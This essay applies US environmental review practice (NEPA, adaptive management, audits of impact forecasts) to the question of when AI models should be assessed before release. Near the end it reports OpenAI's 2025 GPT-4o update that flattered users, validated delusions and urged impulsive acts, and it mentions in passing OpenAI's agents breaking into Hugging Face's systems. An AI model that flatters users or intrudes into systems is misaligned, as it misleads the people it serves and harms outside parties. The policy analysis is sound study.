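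*Metcalf v. Daley* (2000) illustrates the problem. In 1996 the federal fisheries agency agreed to help the Makah, a tribe in Washington State, obtain an international quota for hunting grey whales. More than a year later, it completed an environmental assessment, a shorter study than an EIS, and found no significant impact. The appeals court held that the agency had committed itself too early and ordered it to start again under conditions that would ensure an objective evaluation. The agency repeated the study in the right order and again found no significant impact. In 2002 the same court required a full EIS.

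Developers become more committed to releasing an AI model as they build it. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and will earn $3 billion. A developer that abandons the plan before training gives up a profit of $2 billion. One that abandons the finished model gives up $3 billion in revenue, since it cannot recover the training cost. The loss from stopping has risen by half, although the danger is the same. A launch date, customers who have planned around it and engineers who have spent a year on the project make stopping harder still. By NEPA's reasoning, an assessment just before release comes late. Some proposals would therefore have developers make safety cases before training continues, and OpenAI says it now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training (Mowshowitz quotes the announcement).

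The argument has limits. Unlike a dam, a finished model can be partly withdrawn. The developer can keep the model on its own servers, sell a restricted version or use the research in the next model. OpenAI's decision to shelve Astra shows that a company can stop after it has spent the money. A study at the start of training would also have less to examine, because there would be no finished model to test. Up-front assessment thus has a small Collingridge dilemma, since a study early enough to change the plan has the least evidence. Developers could ease it by making a rough forecast before training, stating in it which test results would stop the release, and then testing the finished model.

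### People who never agreed to the trial

Doctors need patients' consent to test a new drug on them. Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher of technology at Delft University of Technology, applies a similar idea to whole societies. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016), he argues that introducing a technology is a social experiment when people have little experience of it and cannot reliably foresee its effects. This description fits iterative deployment unusually well, because the developer says openly that it releases models partly to learn from the results.

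The user of a chatbot accepts terms of service, which is a thin form of consent. Many of the people who bear the risks accept nothing. A teacher whose pupils hand in generated essays did not sign up for the experiment, and neither did the staff of Hugging Face when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Asking everyone is not a workable answer, because a single refusal could then block any technology that affects the public. Van de Poel instead lists 16 conditions for a responsible experiment. Several of them stand in for individual consent:

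- the people affected are informed;
- bodies with democratic legitimacy approve the experiment;
- the people affected can influence how it is set up, monitored and stopped;
- they can withdraw from it;
- vulnerable people are kept out of it, given extra protection or benefit particularly from it.

Few AI releases meet these conditions. A person can stop using a chatbot but cannot withdraw from an economy in which employers use one. Elected bodies rarely approve a model before launch.

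Prior study would not necessarily solve the consent problem, because a developer could spend a year on an excellent assessment and then release the model without asking anyone for consent. Public comment and approval by a legitimate body come closer to consent, but NEPA provides only the comment. Patients who might gain from an AI system also did not agree to go without it while others studied it, so consent alone cannot settle which default is fair. Van de Poel developed his framework as an alternative to judging technologies by predictions of their social effects, which he thought too speculative, so it fits poorly with the view that everything should be decided in advance.

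One of his conditions nonetheless strongly supports study before release. An experiment on society is acceptable only if there is no other reasonable way to gain the knowledge, so a developer may not learn from the public what it could have learned in a laboratory. Under this rule, OpenAI could probably justify using GPT-3's release to find out how common various kinds of spam were, since it could not have learned this in a laboratory, but not releasing a model to find out whether it gives usable help with making a poison, because chemists can test that in private. The developer must show why it could not have learned each thing it hopes to learn from release more safely, though it need not foresee everything.

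### Rivals and the cost of waiting

Competition gives developers a reason to skip even the studies they think are worthwhile. When the safety researcher Steven Adler left OpenAI (Fortune, 2025), he called the race to AGI a very risky gamble. He described the industry as stuck in a bad equilibrium, where a company that wants to act responsibly still has to speed up because others may cut corners.

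Suppose two developers with similar models are each deciding whether to spend two more months on testing, which would cut the chance of a serious accident from 4 per cent to 1 per cent. An accident would cost the world $100 billion, of which the developer would pay $5 billion in lawsuits and lost business. If only one developer tests, it would lose $1 billion in business to the other.

Testing is worth $3 billion to the world (3 per cent of $100 billion) but only $150 million to the developer that pays for it. Each developer is $850 million better off if it skips the tests, whatever its rival does, so both skip them and neither gains customers from the other. A rule that made both test would leave each $150 million better off, before subtracting the cost of the tests and of two months' delay. A developer can therefore discount harm to others without malice, and can sincerely support a law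 requiring tests that it would not run on its own.

The argument would be weaker if the developer in the example had to pay for more than a third of the damage, because it would then test without any rule. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, takes a similar view. According to Tom's Hardware, he called the proposal to slow frontier development a distraction, pointed to the civil and criminal liability that companies face for rogue agents, and said that laboratories whose experiments had become unsafe should be shut down. Liability works as long as the company can pay for the damage and a court can trace it to the product. It gives little protection against the largest accidents, because a company cannot pay more than it has, however large the damage.

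Companies in a race also care about more than money. OpenAI has paused work to its own disadvantage, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who grasps the stakes (quoted in Willison, 2026). He wrote this while arguing that the world will need powerful, aligned AI to secure infrastructure and defend against rogue agents, so he also sees a danger in waiting. A rule that delayed every model equally would delay the models needed for defense.

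Publishing an assessment might intensify the race among AI developers. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models teams that trade safety for speed, and finds that the danger rises with the number of teams and with how much they know about one another's capabilities. A detailed public assessment would give rivals that knowledge. The paper's model is very simple, but it gives a reason to send the most sensitive findings to a regulator and publish a summary.

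### Proposals for approval and for impact statements

Licensing has had support from within the industry. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Sam Altman proposed an agency that would license the most capable models, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asked for a safety review like the one the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) conducts before a drug goes on sale. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley included licensing by an independent body in a legislative framework that September. Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop developed the comparison with the FDA in *Safe before sale* (2023), a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute in London, and proposed that developers prove to a regulator that their models are safe enough.

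Proposals closer to NEPA would require a document but not permission. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2018), from the AI Now Institute, drew on environmental review to propose public assessments of the software that government agencies use to make decisions. For frontier models, the nearest American equivalent is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in 2026. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2*, the bill would extend the approach of existing state laws nationwide, requiring published safety frameworks, reports on models, incident reports and reports on the risks of internal use. As under NEPA, a developer could meet these duties and still release a model that its own report described as dangerous.

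AI models have also faced something like government approval without a settled procedure. In the summer of 2026, Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch — and bigger departure* remarked that the only important question about a new language model had lately been whether the Trump administration would allow anyone to use it. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 then came out on the same day. When permission depends on an administration's judgement and there is no published statement of effects, the public has less to examine than it would with an FDA review or an EIS.

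### Seven weeks at the top

Critics of prior study say that it could never keep up. In 2020 CEQ examined 1,276 impact statements that agencies had finished between 2010 and 2018. The median time from the first public notice to the final decision was three and a half years, and a quarter took more than six. Agencies have since become faster. CEQ's update of January 2025 put the median for 2024 at a little over two years, near the two-year limit that Congress set in 2023. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, counted 17 changes of the leading model between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median leader kept its place for about seven weeks. At that rate, the lead would change hands many times during a single study:

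| Length of study | Example | Changes of the leading model in that time |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 years | Median EIS, 2010–2018 | About 25 |
| 2 years | Legal limit for an EIS | About 15 |
| 1 year | Legal limit for an environmental assessment | About 7 |
| 6 months | OpenAI's work on GPT-4 before release | 3 or 4 |
| 2 months | A short, narrow study | 1 |

The comparison exaggerates the difficulty of assessing models before release, although a two-year study of a single model would be of little use to anyone deciding whether to release it. Epoch's count covers all companies together. Each company replaces its own best model less often than the lead changes hands, so several teams could assess different companies' models at the same time. Much of the time an EIS takes is spent waiting for money, engineering designs and other permits, not on analysis. The pace of AI is also partly a result of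 companies' choices. Robinson complains that he and his colleagues "were so busy sprinting" that they seldom considered big changes. People who think this pace is dangerous would see some benefit in a study that slowed it, although a national rule would slow only the companies it binds.

Supporters of prior study need not ask for an environmental impact statement (EIS). Agencies already save time by studying a whole programme once and then examining only what is new about each project. A developer could likewise assess a family of models in depth, then publish a short supplement for each new model. It could build its tests while the model was still in training and limit the urgent part of the study to severe, irreversible harms, such as help with biological weapons, leaving slower and milder effects to monitoring. Such a study could plausibly take two months, and a common deadline would stop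 any company from gaining by skipping it.

Even two months may be too short. *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (*Financial Times*, 2025) quotes a GPT-4 tester who said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. A supplement that examines only what has changed also assumes that the developer knows what has changed, which depends on the smooth progress that Mowshowitz doubts. Assessors could guard against this by requiring a full study whenever a model scores far above its predecessor or begins to work without supervision, but they would have to choose those thresholds before they knew what the next model could do.

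## Adaptive management under the US environmental review law

An assessment short enough to keep up with AI releases would leave many effects to be found by monitoring after release. US land agencies have combined prior study with later monitoring in this way for decades. Under adaptive management, their environmental impact statements also describe what the agencies will measure after approval and how they will respond to the results.

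### Holling's objection to the single study

The Canadian ecologist C.S. Holling presented adaptive management in *Adaptive Environmental Assessment and Management* (1978), a book he edited. He was reacting to the kind of assessment that NEPA requires. According to Glicksman and Page, he thought that one comprehensive study before a decision produced neither better science nor well-informed officials. He wanted specialists to combine environmental, economic and social knowledge from the first stage of design and to keep doing so after the project was running.

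His objection depends on how ecosystems behave. Congress and the land agencies built their system when most people expected a disturbed forest or river to return to a stable state. Ecologists now describe ecosystems as continually changing, so a forecast can be sound when an agency publishes it and badly wrong ten years later.

The Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) endorsed adaptive management in its 1997 study of NEPA's first 25 years. It described the existing approach as "predict, mitigate, and implement" and proposed adding two steps, monitor and adapt. (Mitigating an effect means avoiding, reducing or compensating for it.) Officials usually stopped after publishing the environmental impact statement, so protection depended on the accuracy of their predictions. CEQ also expected agencies that accepted more uncertainty at the outset to be able to start projects earlier and spend less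 on the initial analysis. But it recommended the method only where permanent damage was unlikely, the agency could change the project after it began, and there was an opportunity to repair harm.

CEQ's most detailed example came from the Gulf of Mexico. In the early 1970s oil companies were preparing to drill in deep water near the Flower Garden Banks, a group of coral reefs, and the effect on the coral was uncertain. The Minerals Management Service, which leased the sea floor, wrote protections into the leases. Companies could not operate on the reefs, had to discharge drilling waste near the sea floor within a four-mile zone, and had to monitor their production sites and the reefs. After years of reports, the Service concluded that drilling was doing no damage and relaxed the monitoring at production sites. But anchors from fishing boats and commercial vessels were damaging the coral severely.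 An environmental group proposed fixed moorings, and the Service supplied staff to help install 12 of them. The annual cost of studying the reefs fell from over $1 million to about $125,000.

This case had several advantages. The lease terms bound the companies, and the Service could update those terms even for older leases. The findings about drilling were favorable, so acting on them saved money, and a dozen moorings were cheap. Acting on monitoring is harder when the findings are bad for the people paying for the project.

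### Eight steps

The law professors Robin Kundis Craig and J.B. Ruhl divided adaptive management into eight steps in a 2014 article that Glicksman and Page quote. The right-hand column below applies the steps to an invented case in which the Forest Service must decide how to manage cattle beside a trout stream.

| Step | Beside the trout stream |
|---|---|
| 1. Define the problem | Cattle trample the banks, and the silt smothers trout eggs |
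| 2. Set goals and objectives | Keep at least 80 per cent of the bank stable while grazing continues |
| 3. Determine the baseline | Survey the banks, which are now 85 per cent stable |
| 4. Develop conceptual models | Either the number of cattle does the damage, or their arrival in spring, when the banks are wet |
| 5. Select future actions | Put 300 cattle on one stretch from May and 300 on a similar stretch from July |
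| 6. Implement them | Graze both stretches in this way for three seasons |
| 7. Monitor | Survey both stretches every October |
| 8. Evaluate and return to step 1 | If only the May stretch crumbles, move all grazing to July |

Step 4 is the easiest to leave out. Without it, the Service would put 300 cattle on the whole stream in May, see the banks decline and cut the herd to 200. The banks might recover, but nobody would learn that 300 cattle could have grazed there safely from July. In a memorandum to the Interior Department's bureaus, *Coordinating Adaptive Management (AM) and National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) Processes*, Noble (2018) repeats the department's warning that adaptive management is not trial and error. The agency has to state its uncertainty as competing hypotheses that predict different results.

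Craig and Ruhl wanted agencies free to make more decisions and spread them over time, so that the division between work before and after approval would matter much less. NEPA puts most of the work before approval. Eric Biber, another law professor, points out that each new review costs money and invites a lawsuit, which discourages agencies from making the repeated decisions that adaptive management needs.

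### Writing later changes into the statement

Agencies reduce this conflict by studying possible changes before they need them. Under an Interior Department rule of 2008, a bureau using adaptive management was to identify the actions it might take in response to monitoring and analyse their effects, either in the first statement or in a later one. Noble's memorandum lists what the first statement should contain. For the trout stream, the Service would describe:

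- the initial plan for 300 cattle, and what it did not know about their effects;
- the October surveys, and how it would make sure that they took place;
- the 80 per cent goal, and the result that would set off a change;
- the changes it might then make, such as a later start or a smaller herd, with the likely effects of each;
- the people who would oversee the process, and how they would settle disputes.

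If the banks fell below the threshold, the Service could move the cattle without starting a new review. The NEPA Task Force's *Modernizing NEPA Implementation* (2003), a report by federal officials to CEQ, describes two ways of studying such changes in advance. An agency can analyse the mildest and the most intrusive measures and treat everything between them as covered. If it is considering only a few measures, it can analyse each one separately. In either case, it must do further analysis before taking any step outside the range it has studied, such as raising the herd to 400.

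Some people told the Task Force that agencies would use adaptive management to avoid thinking carefully before they acted. The Task Force answered that an agency must predict the effects of its later adjustments as well as those of its first action. On that view, adaptive management requires more study at the start than an ordinary environmental impact statement does, which is hard to reconcile with CEQ's hope of spending less on the first analysis.

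Judges have varied in how much detail they expect from adaptive management plans. In 2012 a federal court in Oregon considered grazing permits that the Forest Service had renewed without a new assessment, although cattle had damaged springs. The Service said it would address the damage through adaptive management. The judge dismissed this as "a plan to make a plan" and held that the Service needed more concrete measures for harm it already knew about. By contrast, in 2010 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, approved an adaptive plan with 13 pages of specific protective measures for about 2,000 gas wells in Wyoming.

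In 2014 a trial court in Washington found a plan with a much looser commitment sufficient under NEPA. The Bureau of Land Management (BLM), which manages most federal land open to drilling, had set seven measurable standards for a gas development, including the size of the elk population. If monitoring showed a breach, a management team would meet and decide whether to adopt one of six suggested measures. A breach obliged officials only to hold a meeting, so the standards did not work as triggers.

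### When the method is suitable

The NEPA Task Force thought that many federal actions were unsuited to adaptive management. It asked agencies to consider eight things before choosing it:

- whether they can clearly define the outcome they want;
- how large the environmental effects could be;
- whether they can measure progress towards the outcome;
- what monitoring the project would need;
- what the monitoring and any corrections would cost;
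- whether they are committed to paying for both and following through;
- whether they need the flexibility;
- whether regulators and the people affected accept the method and will commit to it.

These are sensible questions, and a developer could ask nearly all of them about an AI release. But the Task Force did not set a minimum standard for any of them, so an agency without secure funding for monitoring could consider the question and still go ahead. The Task Force was more specific about monitoring itself, advising that agencies need a baseline, agreed thresholds, and effects that appear soon enough after the action. Contamination that takes 40 years to reach a well would fail the timing requirement, because 40 years of pollution would already be in the ground by the time anyone measured it.

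Noble is firmer about when the method may be the wrong choice. In her memorandum, she warns against it when the agency cannot revisit the decision, monitoring would not provide useful information, people cannot agree on measurable objectives, the agency has little control over the outcome, or the risks of learning are too high. For example, an agency cannot revisit the decision to build a dam once the reservoir has flooded the valley, so officials can use adaptive management to adjust how much water they release but not to decide whether to build the dam.

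### Mitigation that nobody checked

An agency can avoid a full impact statement if its environmental assessment finds no significant impact, and agencies increasingly reached that finding by promising mitigation. For example, if a new road would destroy 20 acres of wetland, a significant effect, the agency might avoid the full statement by promising to create 20 acres elsewhere. If nobody creates the new wetland, or it dries out within two years, the agency has skipped the full statement without making up for the loss.

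The Council on Environmental Quality's *Final Guidance for Federal Departments and Agencies* (2011) responded to this problem. CEQ accepted that agencies could rely on mitigation to avoid a full statement, but asked them to specify each commitment in measurable terms, secure funding, write the commitment into permits and publish the results. It also asked them to check separately whether the mitigation had been carried out and whether it had worked. For the wetland, an official would first confirm that the contractor had dug it, and later that it held water and that plants and birds had moved in. Legal Planet's *New CEQ Guidance on NEPA & Mitigation*, a post on an environmental law blog, welcomed the guidance, noting that agencies did not always carry out their mitigation plans and, when they did, might not monitor the results or make them public.

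CEQ's remedy was weakest once construction had finished. While a federal decision on the project was still pending, CEQ advised agencies to consider corrective steps and further analysis. Once no decision remained, it suggested only that agencies take the failure into account in similar studies, which would not fix the original project. An agency could also proceed without secure funding for mitigation if it disclosed the risk and assessed the consequences, unless it was relying on the mitigation to avoid a full environmental impact statement or another law required the mitigation. The guidance was not binding.

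CEQ had already found in 1997 that agencies did not routinely collect data on the long-term effects of their projects, although its regulations called for monitoring of promised mitigation. The Task Force confirmed the finding in 2003. Around the same time, members of a regional panel told CEQ that agencies rarely identified who was responsible for monitoring and could not easily hold them to account.

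### The Pinedale Anticline

The Pinedale Anticline covers just over 198,000 acres of western Wyoming and contains the country's third-largest natural gas field. Mule deer and pronghorn depend on it to survive harsh winters, and greater sage-grouse live there all year. BLM manages about 80 per cent of the land. Chief Judge Sentelle (2011) recounted the field's history in *Theodore Roosevelt Conservation Partnership v. Salazar*, a D.C. Circuit case about a dispute over the field.

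BLM approved the first large development in 2000. It restricted drilling in seasons when wildlife was vulnerable, required a quarter-mile buffer around sage-grouse mating grounds, and set up a formal adaptive process for monitoring harm and responding to it. The companies then developed the field faster than BLM had predicted. Several asked for exceptions to the seasonal limits, and BLM granted a series of them, as the plan allowed. Wildlife populations declined, at least partly because of the drilling and the people it brought. In 2005 the companies asked for more wells and permission to drill all year.

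The 2000 plan contained most of what Holling's followers would ask for. BLM had a monitoring process and the power to respond, and the decline in deer was visible. But BLM granted exceptions that loosened the limits on drilling while the deer became scarcer. Exceptions are attractive to an agency because a company asks for them, explains its reasons and waits for an answer, while the deer have no way to request tighter limits.

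BLM's second plan, in 2008, had stronger mechanisms. It allowed up to 4,399 wells and lifted the seasonal limits in parts of a core area, but concentrated the drilling there and reduced the maximum number of well pads from 700 to 600. Companies suspended their leases on the edges of the field for at least five years and had to pay into a fund for monitoring and mitigation, starting with at least $4.2 million and rising with each well to a maximum of $36 million. If mule deer numbers fell by 15 per cent from their 2005–06 level, BLM would begin a sequence of mitigation measures.

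This threshold was much closer to a true trigger than a promise to hold a meeting, although it called for mitigation and did not automatically stop drilling. The 2005–06 baseline was a weakness because the field had by then been under development for five years and wildlife had already declined. If a herd of 1,000 had fallen to 700 by the baseline year, a 15 per cent trigger would not take effect until 595 were left, about 40 per cent below the original number. An agency that resets the baseline with each new plan can meet its own standard every time while the herd shrinks.

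The Theodore Roosevelt Conservation Partnership, whose members hunt in the area, sued, arguing that BLM should have studied a plan that capped or reduced drilling until the wildlife recovered. Sentelle disagreed. He found that BLM had studied a reasonable range of alternatives, because it had defined its purpose as acting on the companies' proposal and had considered rejecting that proposal outright. If the deer needed less drilling, he reasoned, BLM could refuse the proposal and make a separate plan for them, but NEPA did not require it to make that plan. The court also accepted BLM's finding that the new drilling plan would prevent "unnecessary or undue degradation" of the land, as a different statute requires (Environmental Law Reporter's *Theodore Roosevelt Conservation Partnership v. Salazar* (2011) summarises the ruling).

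The hunters complained, more basically, that BLM had failed to carry out the adaptive management and mitigation it had committed to, according to The Herald Times' *Court rules in favor of energy development*. The trial judge, Richard Leon, held that the claim about enforcing the 2000 plan was moot, meaning there was no longer a live dispute, because the 2008 plan had replaced it. The appeals court affirmed. An agency that neglects an adaptive plan can therefore escape a lawsuit over it by adopting another, which is a serious gap in a method that depends on agencies keeping their promises after approval.

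Hall Sawyer and colleagues, wildlife biologists who followed the deer herd for 17 years, reported in 2017 that its numbers had fallen by 36 per cent during the development period, even though companies had drilled several wells from each pad and piped liquids away to reduce truck traffic, and hunters had killed 45 per cent fewer deer. The deer stayed on average about 900 metres further from well pads than expected from their movements before development, and they showed no sign of getting used to the wells. Hard winters and drought also kill deer, so drilling may not explain the whole decline. The 36 per cent is measured from the start of development, so it cannot show when the herd crossed a threshold measured from 2005–06. But the deer's long avoidance of the wells suggests that the field took away habitat that the mitigation did not restore.

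### A plan that failed in court

In 2007 a federal judge in California rejected an adaptive plan to protect the delta smelt, a small fish that lives where the Sacramento and San Joaquin rivers meet. Large pumps there, which send water south to farms and cities, can kill the fish. The Fish and Wildlife Service had concluded that the pumping would not jeopardise the species, relying partly on an adaptive process. When measurements crossed certain levels, a group of biologists would meet and could recommend changes to the pumping, but a separate management team could reject their advice.

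In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Kempthorne*, Judge Oliver Wanger held that this was not enough, because nothing in the process made it reasonably certain that anyone would act in time to protect the fish. He remarked that adaptive schemes "do not fit neatly" within the rules under the Endangered Species Act. He later limited the pumping while the Service wrote a new opinion.

Under both the smelt plan and the elk plan that a court accepted seven years later, a breach led to a meeting that might produce no action, but the laws behind the plans differed. NEPA requires an agency to consider and disclose harm, and a plan to meet and discuss the harm at least shows that officials have thought about it. The Endangered Species Act forbids federal agencies to jeopardise a protected species, so the Service had to show that the fish would be safe. This requirement is closer to a safety case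 than to an impact statement. Adaptive management gave the smelt real protection only because a judge could measure the plan against a standard that the agency had not written.

### The record

Glicksman and Page note that scholars had long lamented the limited success of adaptive management on public land. *Adaptive Management of Biological Systems* (2013), a review by Martin Westgate and two colleagues, is the best-known attempt to count the successes. Their search found 1,336 articles, but only 61, fewer than 5 per cent, explicitly claimed to put the method into practice. Those 61 articles described 54 projects, only 13 of which had published monitoring data to support them. Even these 13 projects varied widely in whether they used a conceptual model, continued monitoring or compared different actions.

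The review counts only published work, so it misses managers who adapted sensibly but never wrote an article about it, and it probably makes the record look worse than it is. But others can't learn from a project that publishes no data, and shared learning is one of the main reasons for using the method. Westgate and colleagues still saw no clearly better framework than adaptive management for managing complex natural systems under uncertainty, and they thought a small but growing number of projects were applying it well.

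In *Adaptive Management in the Courts* (2010), Ruhl and Robert Fischman examined lawsuits over what agencies called adaptive management. They concluded that agencies mostly practised a diluted version, which they named "a/m-lite", that resembled ad hoc contingency planning more than planned learning. In the trout stream example, such an agency would promise to monitor the banks and adjust as necessary, without competing models, a firm threshold or any particular adjustment in mind. The lawsuits show that agencies defended such plans in court as adaptive management, but not how common the plans were, because lawsuits probably over-represent weak plans.

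Monitoring lapses partly because the money runs out. An agency pays for the impact statement before approval, when it needs the document to proceed, but it must find money for monitoring every year after the road or wells are built. CEQ acknowledged in 2011 that agencies may be unable to identify funds from future budgets, and asked only that they commit to seeking them.

The information can also be unwelcome. Suppose a manager spends $200,000 a year counting deer. If the herd is healthy, the money looks wasted. If it is declining, she has to restrict a project that her agency approved and a company has paid for. A bad result can also oblige the agency to supplement its analysis and can give opponents material for a lawsuit. The Task Force observed that agencies are generally reluctant to admit that they cannot be sure of a project's effects. Agencies also told the Task Force that they did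 not want their procedural duties under NEPA to continue indefinitely, which gives them little reason to keep monitoring.

These incentives also explain why it is so hard to say how often the predictions in impact statements are correct, since the data needed to correct a project would also test the forecast. Glicksman and Page recommend triggers, and they also advise agencies to state clear goals, record the baseline, monitor thoroughly and prepare a range of responses. Encouragingly, the same steps would help an agency survive a lawsuit. But the elk plan survived with less, so the risk of losing in court pushes agencies to follow only some of this advice.

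### What remains in force

NEPA still requires impact statements, but it does not mention adaptive management or list monitoring among the things a statement must cover. CEQ conceded in 1997 that courts had not generally found a duty to monitor in the law. Such duties came mainly from CEQ's regulations, which required agencies to adopt a monitoring and enforcement programme for mitigation where applicable and to carry out the mitigation they had committed to in their decisions.

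CEQ withdrew those regulations effective April 2025, after President Trump revoked the 1977 order under which it had issued binding rules. Each agency now follows its own procedures. The Interior Department also cut back its NEPA regulations that year and moved most of its procedures into a handbook, which is easier to change than a regulation. The 2011 guidance, which was never binding, interpreted the withdrawn CEQ rules.

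One provision of the statute does require agencies to re-evaluate earlier analysis. Since 2023, an agency that has studied a whole programme may rely on that analysis for five years, unless substantial new circumstances or information bear on it. After that, it must re-evaluate the analysis and its underlying assumptions before relying on it again. This requirement applies only when the agency wants to use the old study for a new decision, so it doesn't cover a gas field that already has all its permits.

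In *Seven County* (2025), the Supreme Court required judges to defer to agencies on how much detail an environmental impact statement needs, so that deference extends to adaptive plans. A judge who thought a set of promises was merely a plan to make a plan would now have less room to reject it under NEPA. The Court added that a flawed statement need not lead a judge to cancel a project unless there is reason to believe the agency might have decided differently with a better one.

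Neither change affects the Endangered Species Act, so a plan like the one for the delta smelt would still have to show more than an intention to hold meetings. Agencies can also still write thresholds and required responses into leases and permits, as the Minerals Management Service did to protect the Flower Garden Banks.

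## Whether use reveals what earlier study misses

Under most adaptive plans, officials watch for harms listed in advance, such as a fall in the number of deer. Advocates of iterative deployment say that use also exposes harms that nobody listed, and others that testers looked for and failed to find.

### Rare failures and large numbers

Suppose a model gives dangerous advice about mixing two medicines once in every 100,000 conversations. A developer that runs 10,000 test conversations has only about a 9.5 per cent chance of seeing the failure, because the chance that all 10,000 avoid it is 0.99999^10,000, or about 90.5 per cent. After 10 million conversations with the public, the failure should have happened about 100 times.

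A system can also pass every test and still fail many times in use. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 5 per cent when p is roughly 3/n. After 10,000 tests without a failure, a developer can therefore be 95 per cent confident only that fewer than about 3 conversations in 10,000 will fail. At that rate, 10 million conversations would still contain 3,000 failures. Lowering the limit to 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 tests without a failure, which is feasible if software can write the questions and mark the answers, but not if a doctor has to read each answer.

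This arithmetic assumes that test conversations are a fair sample of real ones, which they seldom are. A pharmacist who suspects the problem can ask only about medicines, and may find in an afternoon a failure that the public would meet once in 100,000 conversations. But the failure might occur only late in a long conversation with a frightened person who has described her symptoms bit by bit. If so, 300,000 short, calm questions might never produce it, and the developer could infer nothing about the rate in real use from finding no failures in testing.

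*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that methods for anticipating misuse remain immature, particularly for frontier models, because what these models can do depends on their context, the wording of requests and the tools connected to them. It adds that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. Testing therefore misses some harms because nobody thought of them.

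Scale helps only if the developer can recognise the harm in its data. The 100 cases of bad medical advice are scattered among 10 million conversations that nobody will read. Suppose the developer uses a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into categories, and it catches 90 of the 100 cases but also wrongly flags one harmless conversation in every 1,000. Staff would have to find the 90 real cases among about 10,000 false alarms, which would take some 500 hours at three minutes each. A large company could easily manage that, but it would build such a classifier only after somebody had thought of dangerous medical advice as a risk. If nobody has, the developer depends on complaints, and a patient who falls ill may not complain because they may never suspect the chatbot's advice.

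### How often impact statements were right

Environmental agencies have published thousands of forecasts, and researchers have checked some of them against finished projects. Paul Culhane described one American audit in Environment Canada's conference proceedings, *Audit and Evaluation in Environmental Assessment and Management* (1987). His team drew 150 impact statements at random from those filed between 1974 and 1978, then chose 29 projects to study in the field, including dams, roads, housing, forest plans and nuclear plants.

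The 29 statements contained 1,105 forecasts. Fewer than a quarter gave a number, almost two-thirds were purely verbal, and only one stated a numerical probability. To check 239 of the predicted effects, the team searched agency records and held 120 interviews with people who knew the projects. It rated only 65 outcomes (27 per cent) as close to the forecast. Another 64 fell within forecasts so vague that they could hardly be wrong. For example, the statement for a housing development in St. Paul, Minnesota, predicted that the schools had room for the new pupils. Enrolment was already falling, so the local school could have lost pupils or nearly doubled in size without contradicting the forecast.

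Only 15 outcomes were plainly inconsistent with the forecast. In one, the statement for a Virginia suburb said there was "no possibility" that bullets would overshoot a nearby firing range, but in April 1983 military police hit several houses and gardens with a few dozen stray bullets. The officials had thought of this danger and dismissed it, so a longer list of possible harms would not have helped them. In another case, the Army Corps of Engineers correctly forecast the channel it deepened in a Massachusetts harbour but not how ships would use it. The deeper channel was meant for larger tankers, but the number of deep vessels fell from between 30 and 50 a year to between 15 and 25 because the power station that was the main customer for such tankers closed.

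The team found only three effects that were missing from the statements. The one harmful effect among them came from dredging in Tacoma harbour, which stirred up sediment that later studies showed to be toxic. The statements also badly understated four other harmful effects. This seems to favour prior study, since the statements listed nearly everything that went wrong, even when they misjudged its size. But the method was poor at finding surprises, because the team relied on people familiar with the projects to mention them. The team also found adequate measurements for only 53 per cent of the effects it examined, and had only nine sets of figures on wildlife and plants, which are among the things environmental review is meant to protect. Culhane judged the forecasts "not inaccurate", and chose the double negative deliberately.

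Other audits used stricter or narrower tests. Buckley (1991), in *Auditing the precision and accuracy of environmental impact predictions in Australia*, tested only predictions that gave a figure he could check. Their average accuracy was 44 per cent. It was 33 per cent where the impact turned out worse than predicted and 53 per cent where it was as severe as predicted or milder. A later British audit, *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects*, examined 865 predictions from 28 projects. The auditors could check only 56 per cent of them, but judged 79 per cent of those accurate or nearly so. These figures are not comparable because each audit defined success differently. EIANZ, a professional body for environmental practitioners in Australia and New Zealand, summarises the mixed evidence by saying that assessors rarely miss an impact altogether but often overestimate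 or underestimate it.

In the same volume as Culhane, Donald Hunsaker and Donald Lee compared forecasts of accidents with what happened. In 1976 US regulators estimated that a large loss of coolant at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant would expose the surrounding population to about 1,100 person-rem of radiation (the sum of everyone's individual doses). After the 1979 accident, estimates of the dose ranged from 300 to 3,500, with an average of 1,900. The forecast was roughly right about the harm, although the accident involved wrongly closed valves, a valve that stuck open and operators who turned off cooling pumps. At an oil store in Louisiana, by contrast, officials had expected only localised fires. A fire there in 1978 killed a worker, burned for six days and involved the release of 72,000 barrels of oil. Hunsaker and Lee chose sites where accidents had happened, so their cases can't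 show how often such forecasts succeed.

AI developers probably cannot match even this mixed record. An official assessing a new road can consult decades of experience with roads, and the known quantity of radioactive material in a reactor limits the damage any accident can do. A developer has no comparable limit for a new model. The audits suggest that listing possible harms is easier than estimating their size, as OpenAI found with GPT-3. On this evidence, use improves on earlier study mainly by correcting estimates of how large the harms are.

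### The flattering update to GPT-4o

A sycophantic chatbot tries to please its user at the expense of honest or sensible answers. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, very sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread reports that it supported delusions and destructive ideas. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time (OpenAI, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*).

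Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests of skills such as maths, coding and conversation, and safety tests that focused on what a malicious person could do with the model. Experienced staff also talked to the model to judge whether it behaved well, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check". Finally, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of customers in an A/B test, which compares results between users given different versions of a product.

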